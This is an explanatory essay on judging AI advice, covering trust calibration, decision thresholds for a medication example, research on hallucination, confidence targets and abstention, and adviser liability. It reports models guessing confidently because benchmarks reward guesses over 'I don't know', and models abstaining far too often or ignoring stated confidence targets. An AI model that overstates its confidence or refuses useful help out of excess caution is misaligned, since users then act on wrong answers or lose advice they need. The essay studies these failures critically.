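Aids for judging an AI's advice may work better if they adapt to how much the user trusts the system at that moment. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered 30 questions with an AI's help, learned the right answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. They made these errors even though the AI stated well-calibrated confidence every time.

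The researchers had the AI add reasons for its answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust rose above 8. In a test with a small language model, 60 members of the public answered science questions, half of them with these added reasons. The figures cover cases where the person's initial answer differed from the model's.

| | No additions | Reasons matched to trust |
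|---|---|---|
| **Right answers rejected when trust was low** | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| **Wrong answers accepted when trust was high** | 56.4% | 42.4% |

In the earlier experiments with a simulated AI, adding supporting reasons to every answer worked less well and made doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause before the final decision also improved decisions when trust was high, but a message claiming that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not.

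These groups were small, and the added reasons may have changed which participants reached high or low trust, so the moments compared may not have been equally difficult. The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI, which Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer from the history of the interaction, with poor results. But a user knows how she feels about the chatbot, and can do something similar herself. When she feels very sure of it, she can ask for the best reasons its recommendation might be wrong, and wait before acting. When she is about to dismiss it, she can read its reasons first.

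### Deciding about the medicine

The woman can now work through her own decision in four steps.

1. **Estimate B and L.** Measured against carrying on with the pills, B is 100 and L is 900, so her threshold is 0.9.

2. **Estimate p.** She starts with the 68% chance that the chatbot is right when it contradicts her doctor. She asks again with the opposite slant and discards the advice if the recommendation changes. It doesn't, and a second model agrees with the first. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 for that agreement raises p to roughly 77%.

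3. **Follow, check or decline.** If ringing the pharmacist costs her 20 and the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, the woman should decline the advice if p is below about 0.61, check it if p is between 0.61 and 0.96, and follow it without checking if p is higher still. At 77%, following the advice unchecked would lose her 130 on average, while checking would gain her about 29. So she rings.

4. **Update p and act.** If the pharmacist confirms the advice, p rises to about 97% and she can stop, in whatever way the pharmacist recommends. If the pharmacist disagrees, p falls to about 27% and she carries on. She adds the result to her record only once she has better evidence of who was right.

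Her estimates can be quite rough. She would ring the pharmacist for any p between 61% and 96% if L is 900, and for any L between about 135 and 2,140 if p is 77%. If she can't reach a pharmacist or her doctor, she should keep taking the pills until she can, because 77% is below her threshold.

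## Can an AI system weigh its errors as its user would?

In the medicine example, the woman has had to do all the weighing herself. A chatbot could do some of it by abstaining, or declining to answer when it isn't sure enough. Because she has nine times as much to lose as to gain, she would want it to recommend stopping only when it was more than 90% likely to be right, and otherwise to say that it didn't know. If it said that, she would keep to her fallback and lose nothing. Whether a chatbot can do this depends largely on how its developer trains and tests it.

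### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence, partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a test asks for an obscure person's birthday, a model that picks a date at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that abstains has none. Guessing therefore has a better expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Such a test sets both L and the reliance threshold at zero.

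Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and decide which models to keep, so they can end up favoring a model that guesses when unsure over one that abstains. A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

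Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, so they know how a developer uses test scores. Their proof that guessing raises test scores is simple and hard to dispute. They don't measure how much of real models' guessing comes from the tests, and they describe an earlier cause. When a model first learns from text, it can't work out facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. More knowledge would help, but some questions have no answer that a model could find. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100% but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

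### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to put a confidence target in the question itself. This is a stated probability t of being right, below which the model should abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

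Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than t.

A confidence target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 gives 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and a target of 0.9 gives 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is the ratio of L to B in the medicine example. The confidence target t equals the reliance threshold because L/(L + B) = t when B = 1 and L = t/(1 − t).

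Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and AI researchers have scored models in the same way. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily does best when the penalty is small, while one that often declines to answer does best when the penalty is large, and developers have no obvious way to agree on the right size. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best whatever its size by adjusting how often it answers.

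The 2026 paper tested this on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. The scores below are averages per question.

| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy with the consistency check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same with the consistency check |
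|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score when there was a stated penalty for errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

All four models abstained more often as the target rose, so they responded to the stated penalty for errors. But without the check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question. At the woman's ratio of loss to gain, these models gave far too many wrong answers instead of abstaining.

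### Training a model to abstain

Developers can use the same scoring rule in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for some outputs and penalises others. The simplest method fixes the penalty in advance. If the penalty for a wrong answer is always λ, the best policy is to answer when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, which sets λ at 1 to target a threshold of 0.5. Another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. Neither suits a general chatbot very well, because the woman would need a model trained with a penalty of 9 and someone asking about restaurants would need a different one.

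A single model trained to follow whatever target the user states would be more useful. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They varied the target, t, at random during training and penalised errors by t/(1 − t). The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and it abstained too much even when the target was zero.

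They then trained the model to state its confidence instead, and left the comparison with t to a separate rule. They derived the new reward by averaging the reward for answering or abstaining over all possible targets. A model that states confidence c receives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is q, its average reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c = q. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.49 by stating 70%, but only 0.45 by stating 50% or 90%. The reward therefore favours accurate confidence, and each user can apply her own threshold to the stated number.

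This worked better. On a hard mathematics test, abstaining improved the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.81 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5. The small model's stated confidence was also about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although the model answered far fewer questions correctly. A model can apparently learn to judge its own answers without learning many more facts.

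He and colleagues think the first attempt failed because of how the training method scales rewards. The model produces several responses to each question, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions are 0.5 above it and the wrong answers 0.5 below. With a penalty of 9, the differences are 4.5. The standard deviation is 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so after the division every abstention counts as +1 and every wrong answer as −1 in both. Because the division removes the size of the penalty, training does little to make the model treat the two targets differently.

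Their method leaves out the division. The penalty is then 99 at a target of 0.99 and grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets can dominate the training. To limit this, they shrink all the rewards at high targets by a common factor, and shrink them more as training goes on. This doesn't change which choice is best, because the rewards are all multiplied by the same positive number.

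With this method, another 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the target. As the target t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target therefore had a substantial effect, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would still have received about 81%.

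The results also differed greatly between subjects. The model met every target on school mathematics, but on a version of SimpleQA its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 percentage points. A model with 30 billion parameters did almost as badly. A model can often detect an error in its working on a maths problem, but an invented fact may contain no sign that it is wrong. The woman's question depends mostly on facts about her medicine and her illness, so the mathematics results are a poor guide to how well such a model would serve her.

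### Does confidence control abstention?

When a model abstains, it may be responding to its own uncertainty or merely to words in the prompt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found good evidence that uncertainty affects whether a model abstains. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and worked out its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

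Researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found the pattern of activity that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% when they pushed the model most strongly towards low confidence to 7.0% when they pushed it most strongly towards high confidence.

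But confidence can control abstention without making it useful. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it answered a third of them and 53.7% when it answered nearly all, so it was mostly declining questions without regard to whether it would get them right. GPT-4o was more selective, but abstaining cut its right answers from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions and its wrong answers from about 36% to 13.4%. With a penalty of 9, this would have raised its score from about −263 to −91 per 100 questions. That is a big improvement, but still well below the zero it could have earned by always abstaining. (The prompt urged caution but gave no target.)

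In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to find out why models answer when they shouldn't. They used questions that have no answer, or that the supplied text doesn't answer. The models' internal activity distinguished these from answerable questions fairly well, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of them. Parts of the network that favour answering tend to act early, while the parts that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small program that used the activity of these parts to decide whether to answer was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models were. The models therefore already contain at least some of the information needed for better abstention, but they don't make full use of it.

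### Abstaining often is not the same as following the target

The most direct test of stated targets is Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording to test twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some other models with up to 32 billion. In half of the conditions, he also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often some of the models abstained on 500 factual questions.

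| | Target alone, t = 0.5 | Target alone, t = 0.9 | With the added line, t = 0.5 | With the added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM3 3B** | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| **Tulu 3 8B** | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| **Average of the twelve versions** | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| **OLMo 3.1 32B** | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

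Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 9 barely changed the models' behaviour, but adding one line about the form of the reply changed it greatly. Without that line, the twelve versions on average abstained slightly less at the higher target. Some also answered questions at a high target that they had declined at a lower one. A model that applied the target consistently would not do this unless the target itself changed its confidence. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

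Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But it also didn't rise without the added line, and it barely rose in models that still answered a third of the questions, such as Qwen3-14B.

Moon also compared the models' own decisions with a separate rule, which kept an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeded the target. To estimate that probability, he asked each model whether its answer was correct and converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers. The figures are averages for the twelve versions.

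| Target | Model decides: share answered | Model decides: share of those right | Separate rule: share answered | Separate rule: share of those right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| **0.75** | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| **0.9** | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a target of 0.5, the models were too cautious. They declined many questions worth answering and earned about 5 points per 100 questions, compared with about 18 for the separate rule. At 0.9, they were not selective enough. They abstained on 92% of questions and still lost about 5 points per 100, because they were right on only 81% of the few they answered. Such a model's answers would fall short of the user's threshold, though she might think it careful because it abstained so often.

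To follow a target, a model must estimate p, the probability that its answer is right, compare it with t, and reply accordingly. To test the comparison separately, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was right and asked whether they would give that answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored much higher, at 0.46, but this helped little when it had to judge its own answers.

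The separate rule also has a weakness. Moon converted the models' replies into probabilities using one set of trivia questions, then applied the same conversion to a different set. At a target of 0.75, the rule did worse than always abstaining. A user has the same difficulty with her own record, because figures from one kind of question may not hold for another.

Wording affects larger models as well. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. With four options, even a random guess is right 25% of the time, so it should have answered them all. The prompt described abstaining as asking an "oracle" for advice, which may have made GPT-4o abstain more often. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the confidence target reached 80%. The researchers then generated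 20 rewordings of the prompt, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a target of 100%.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain at targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should then have answered fewer questions as the target rose, but it answered 17% at a target of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but over 90% when Moon added an instruction to keep the reply to a few words. Training on four targets instead of two mostly fixed the reversal between 0.3 and 0.5, but not the jump at 0.75.

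These results don't conflict, because He and colleagues' more successful training used reinforcement learning and about thirteen times as many questions. The results suggest that small models don't respond to stated targets unless their training addresses the problem well. Leading models seem to do better, since all four that Kalai and colleagues tested moved in the right direction. But none of these studies shows a leading model reliably meeting a high target.

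### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI specifies only a vague ranking, in which a right answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. This ranking implies that B and L are both greater than zero but doesn't determine their ratio, so any threshold between 0 and 1 fits it, including 0.01 for the chest pain and 0.9 for the medicine.

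The ranking comes from OpenAI's Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI also ranks hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones, and confident right answers above hedged right ones. It asks its models to express uncertainty when doing so could affect what the user does, especially when a single mistake could cause serious harm. For medical, legal and financial questions, it wants them to give useful information, be open about their limits and suggest a professional where appropriate.

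In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic considers relying on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and criticises needless warnings and refusals that cite unlikely harms.

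Reflection is a sensible standard for reliance, because a person who knew p, B and L would endorse following advice above her threshold and reject following advice below it. But she can't endorse or reject a risk she doesn't know about, so the standard depends on the model conveying its uncertainty well. Neither developer gives its models a target number, which is reasonable when the right number differs so much between users. These documents describe how the developers intend their models to behave, and only tests can show how closely the models do so.

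### What a confidence target leaves out

A chatbot can seldom tell how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and most people wouldn't know how to calculate one. The chatbot could guess the threshold from the subject, but two people with the same illness and the same pills may have different thresholds. It could also ask, "What happened the last time you stopped taking the pills?" The answer would help it estimate L more than the name of the medicine does.

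The woman could instead ask for a probability and compare it with her threshold herself. The number may still be wrong because the model is poorly calibrated or because its provider benefits from confident answers. She should also tell the chatbot what her doctor advised. Otherwise it might correctly estimate its accuracy on such questions at 95%, above her 90% threshold, even though it has only a 68% chance of being right when it contradicts her doctor.

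A single penalty also treats all wrong answers alike. Kalai and colleagues note that overestimating a lift's capacity is much more dangerous than making a small mistake when helping a student to study. Similarly, a chatbot could recommend half the right dose of a medicine or ten times the right dose, and the two errors would harm patients to different degrees.

Open-ended advice is harder still, because it may have no single right answer. Suppose someone asks how to prepare for retirement and receives ten claims, each 95% likely to be right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A chatbot that counted any false claim as a wrong answer would have to abstain at a target of 0.9, even though most of its claims were sound. Whether the person should retire early depends partly on what he wants from life, so there may be no fact for p to describe.

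Marking the doubtful claims in an answer is better than withholding the whole answer. Wu and colleagues trained their small model to mark doubtful steps in mathematical solutions. This improved the ratio of right to wrong claims by 0.18 on their logarithmic scale, compared with 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain was much smaller than when the model accepted or declined whole answers, which suggests that finding the weak part of an answer is harder than judging the answer as a whole.

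Too much caution can also do serious harm. A chatbot that abstains when its confidence is below 90% would protect the woman from a bad recommendation. But if the person with chest pain uses the same chatbot, and its confidence that he needs a hospital is only 50%, it will abstain, and he may sleep it off as he had planned. With B at 990 and L at 10, following the doubtful advice to go would have been worth 490 to him on average.

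Even for the woman, a chatbot would be wrong to abstain below 0.9 if she can ring a pharmacist. Advice that is 77% likely to be right is still worth checking, and "I don't know" would give her nothing to check. The chatbot would help her more by telling her that stopping is probably safe, with a chance of about three in four, and advising her not to stop until a pharmacist has confirmed it.

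## Does an adviser who pays for mistakes give better advice?

If a woman stops taking her medicine on a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital, the chatbot loses nothing. Many people see this as a reason to prefer a human adviser. The who-pays test makes this a rule, under which we judge an adviser by whether the adviser or the people relying on it bear the consequences of its mistakes.

The test's best-known defender is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he argues that people should distrust advice from anyone who doesn't share the losses it can cause. He cites a Babylonian law that put a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. He also thinks a forecaster's investments reveal more than the forecast. *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026) reports Lo's similar view that an AI model's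 duty to its clients "has no teeth" because the model can't suffer as a human adviser can.

There are three reasons to expect better advice from an adviser who pays for mistakes. First, the risk of loss gives the adviser a motive to take care. Second, bad advisers lose money until they give up or go bankrupt, which can happen even if none of them learns anything. Third, a guarantee is evidence of an adviser's quality, because promising to pay for errors is expensive for an adviser who makes many of them.

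### What a guarantee reveals

Suppose each error costs the client 900 and two advisers charge 50 per case. One is wrong in 1% of cases and the other in 10%. Paying for every error would cost the first adviser 9 per case on average and the second 90, so only the first can afford to guarantee it. The table shows how much of the fee each would keep under this guarantee and two weaker ones.

| | Adviser with 1% errors | Adviser with 10% errors |
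|---|---|---|
| **Pays 900 for every error** | 41 | −40 |
| **Pays 900, but only half the errors lead to a successful claim** | 45.50 | 5 |
| **Refunds the fee of 50 after an error** | 49.50 | 45 |

An adviser can afford the full guarantee only if his error rate is below 50/900, or about 5.6%. If he knows his error rate and means to stay in business, a client who sees the offer can infer that his advice is right at least 94% of the time. To establish this by testing him herself, at the 95% standard used earlier for a chatbot's record, she would need 53 right answers in a row. She could make the inference even if he couldn't improve his accuracy by trying harder, because the guarantee only has to reveal how accurate he already is.

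Clients learn much less from the weaker promises. Both advisers can afford to refund the fee, so a refund offer doesn't distinguish them. Nor does a full guarantee if clients can't prove about half of the errors, because both can then afford that too. An adviser who overestimates his accuracy may also offer the guarantee in good faith, and his clients will discover this only when he runs out of money.

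An adviser's inability to pay matters most when errors are rare and very harmful. Suppose an adviser makes one error in 1,000 cases, and each error costs the client 1,000,000. A guarantee he could pay in full would cost him 1,000 per case on average. But if he owns only 5,000, he can't lose more than that, so the guarantee costs him at most 5 per case on average, and he can profitably offer it for a fee of 50. He also has an 82% chance of getting through 200 cases without an error, so he may stay in business for a long time before he goes bankrupt. The Babylonian law avoided this problem, brutally, because even a poor builder could be put to death.

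### What advisers do for themselves

One way to test whether advisers give different advice when they bear the whole gain or loss is to compare what they do for clients with what they do for themselves. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) makes this comparison for estate agents. After adjusting for observable differences between houses, it finds that agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

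A real estate agent's pay explains why he might tell a client to accept an early offer. If he keeps 1.5% of the sale price and waiting adds 3.7% to the price of a $300,000 house, the sale brings in another $11,100, but he receives only $166.50 for more than a week of extra viewings and phone calls. On his own house he keeps nearly all of the increase. Agents' houses may be better in ways not recorded in the data, or agents may be more patient sellers, but the result is what one would expect if agents make little effort when they keep only a small share of the gain.

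Doctors, too, may recommend operations they wouldn't choose for themselves. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. But doctors and their families may also be healthier, or better at judging which operations they need.

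Financial advisers can give bad advice even when they pay for their mistakes. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money just as they told their clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive funds whose managers pick investments, and diversified too little. After fees, advisers and clients both earned about 3% a year less than comparable passive investments, which track a market. Over twenty years, a shortfall of that size leaves an investor with little more than half of what the passive investment would have produced.

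In their 2018 working paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues used records from two firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who had their own accounts. The funds in advisers' accounts charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for the funds in clients' accounts. Advisers' returns were almost the same as their clients', even after the researchers accounted for the commissions advisers earned on their own purchases.

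Most of the advisers went on investing in the same way after they left the industry and had no clients to convince, which suggests that they hadn't bought bad funds only to make their sales pitch convincing. The average adviser would have earned more by copying his clients. The advisers had a lot of skin in the game, so a client who followed Taleb's advice and looked at her adviser's portfolio would have been reassured, even though the funds were bad.

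The advisers sincerely believed in their advice, so having their own money at stake didn't improve it. An investor whose funds rise by 4% when the market rises by 7% sees a gain, and may never notice that he did worse than the market. Other people in finance have made sincere and expensive mistakes too. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a study that found managers who worked with mortgage-backed and similar securities bought property for themselves during the American housing boom of the mid-2000s.

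Losses also did not drive bad advisers out of business. Of the advisers with more than 100 clients, 98.9% were still in business a year later, compared with 81.2% of those with five or fewer. Advisers stayed in business by attracting clients, which someone can do for decades while losing them money. The clients of advisers whose own portfolios were in the worst-performing tenth earned 1.6 percentage points less per year than the clients of those in the best tenth, so there were many worse advisers who could have been forced out.

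Linnainmaa and colleagues studied two firms in one country, and they cite other research in which commissions distorted advice. They don't claim that conflicts of interest are harmless. Their result shows that removing a conflict helps only if the adviser knows of better advice than he gives. The estate agents apparently did, since they got higher prices for their own houses than for their clients'.

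### Buyers who cannot tell what they need

Researchers can seldom tell from field data what would have happened under different rules, so Dulleck and colleagues built a small market in the laboratory. They recruited 936 students to trade for 16 rounds as buyers and sellers of a "credence good", economists' term for something like a car repair, where the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer doesn't. In each round a buyer had an even chance of needing a minor or a major treatment. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 to the buyer. The minor treatment cost the seller 2. The major treatment cost 6 and also cured minor problems. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6.

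In the basic market, sellers could supply the minor treatment and charge for the major one, regardless of what the buyer needed. With liability, they had to supply a treatment that worked.

| | No liability | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyers who chose to trade** | 45% | 82% |
| **Share of the possible gains from trade achieved** | 18% | 84% |
| **Needed the major treatment but got the minor one** | 53% | impossible |
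| **Needed the minor treatment but got the major one** | 6% | 2% |
| **Average price paid** | 7.08 | 7.77 |
| **Buyer's average earnings per round** | 1.00 | 2.12 |

Buyers earned more than twice as much with liability as without it, even though they paid higher prices. Without liability, they earned less than the 1.6 they would have received for not buying.

These are large effects, but the rules made insufficient treatment impossible instead of punishing it. The experiment therefore shows how valuable a perfectly enforced guarantee is to people who can't judge what they are buying. It doesn't show that the threat of a penalty makes sellers more careful. Real courts also enforce guarantees much less reliably. As Dulleck and colleagues point out, a court can't measure a patient's pain, and a treatment may fail because of something the patient did. In the basic market, 27% of the sellers supplied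 the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have cost them nothing.

The experiment also tested whether the risk of losing customers makes sellers treat buyers better. In some markets without liability, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, choose among several sellers, or do both. Among buyers who needed the major treatment, 56% got the minor one with recognition, 73% with choice and 64% with both. All three rates are higher than the original 53%, but not significantly.

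Buyers traded less often after they knew that a seller had cheated them. In the markets without liability, they traded 57% of the time in the round after a sufficient treatment and 32% of the time after an insufficient one. But a buyer who needed only the minor treatment could not learn that his seller would have given him that treatment whatever he needed. In similar experiments that Dulleck and colleagues describe, buyers could always detect poor quality afterwards, and both reputation and competition had large effects. Losing customers is therefore a real penalty for bad advice only where customers can recognise bad advice.

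### Does it help to know who pays?

A client can judge advice by who pays for mistakes only if she knows what the adviser stands to gain or lose and can adjust for it. Regulators often assume that she can adjust, and require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can leave clients worse off.

Cain describes the experiment in a dissertation of the same name. In it, 147 students either guessed the value of coins in a jar or advised a guesser. Advisers could examine the jar closely, while guessers saw it for about ten seconds from a distance. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. The jars held $18.16 on average.

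| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average advice** | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| **Average size of the guesser's error** | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| **Guesser's average earnings per round** | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When advisers knew that the guesser would learn of their conflict of interest, they exaggerated more. Guessers became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. The advice rose by $4.00, while the gap between the advice and the guess rose by only about $2.50. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) trace the exaggeration to two causes. Advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, and they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

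In the first two columns of the table, the adviser's pay seems to have made no difference to the guesser, probably because people tended to underestimate the jars and a moderate exaggeration brought the advice back towards the truth. Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses near their university. The average price was about $190,000. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the guesser didn't know of the conflict and about $255,000 when the guesser did. Pay clearly changed the advice here, even though each pair worked together for four rounds and the adviser had a reputation to protect.

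Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest usually believes what she says, and her patient doesn't know how far to correct for the conflict. Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment and concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can backfire but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Dulleck and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on whether clients discover which advisers misled them.

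It is much better to find an adviser without a conflict of interest than to take conflicted advice and try to correct it. A guesser whose adviser says $24 can't tell whether to subtract $2 or $10.

### An adviser who pays for only one kind of mistake

Making an adviser pay can also produce worse advice. Suppose a human adviser must pay the woman's whole loss of 900 if he wrongly tells her to stop her medicine, but receives nothing extra if he is right. At p = 0.99, she would gain 90 on average by stopping, but telling her to stop would cost him 9 on average, and telling her to continue would cost him nothing. Because he receives none of the gain, his private threshold is 1. Unless he is certain, he will tell her to continue, whether or not that is better for her.

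An adviser will use the same threshold as the person he advises only if his pay reflects both of her possible mistakes. One way is to charge him 900 when he wrongly recommends stopping and 100 when he wrongly recommends carrying on. If p is the probability that stopping is right, recommending stopping costs him 900(1 − p) on average and recommending carrying on costs him 100p. He therefore does best to recommend stopping when p is above 0.9, which is also her threshold. Charging him 90 and 10 would produce the same threshold but give him only a tenth of the incentive to find out what p is.

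Penalizing advisers for both kinds of mistake is hard in practice because missed gains usually go unnoticed. A patient who lands in hospital after stopping her pills on a doctor's advice has an obvious complaint, but one who takes unnecessary pills for twenty years probably never finds out, and would struggle to prove it if she did. The doctor can therefore protect himself by recommending whatever is least likely to lead to a complaint.

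In diagnosis, the safest recommendation for the doctor is often to do more, such as ordering an extra scan so that he can't be blamed for missing an illness. Defensive medicine means tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from blame. Dulleck and colleagues saw little unnecessary treatment in their market with liability, but sellers there always knew what the buyer needed. They note that when diagnosis is uncertain, as it nearly always is in medicine, liability for doing too little encourages doctors to do too much.

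In two studies of American hospitals, greater exposure to malpractice liability seems to have led doctors to provide more treatment, with little or no improvement in health. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) compared elderly heart patients in states that had and hadn't limited malpractice liability. Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors cut hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. *Defensive Medicine* (Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, 2019) used a rule that prevents serving members of the American armed forces from suing over care in military hospitals. It estimates that this immunity reduced spending on inpatients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Neither study shows that liability is useless, because doctors who faced less liability, or none, still had their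 licences, colleagues and consciences as reasons to be careful.

Paying advisers only for the gain causes the opposite problem. An adviser who receives a share of B but bears none of L has a private threshold of zero, so they will recommend acting however doubtful the case is. Dulleck and colleagues cite studies in which American doctors performed more caesarean sections where insurers paid more for them relative to ordinary births.

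A guarantee is also weaker evidence of accuracy if it covers only advice to act. The adviser with a 10% error rate couldn't afford to pay 900 per error if he answered every question on its merits. He could easily afford it if he told nearly everyone to keep to their fallback, because he would owe nothing when that advice was wrong. Before treating such a guarantee as a sign of accuracy, a client should ask how often the adviser recommends acting.

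### Thermometers and tide tables

An adviser doesn't have to suffer for its mistakes to deserve reliance. Nothing happens to a tide table when it is wrong, yet sailors plainly aren't foolish to risk their boats on it. The same is true of people who rely on thermometers, dictionaries and tables of logarithms.

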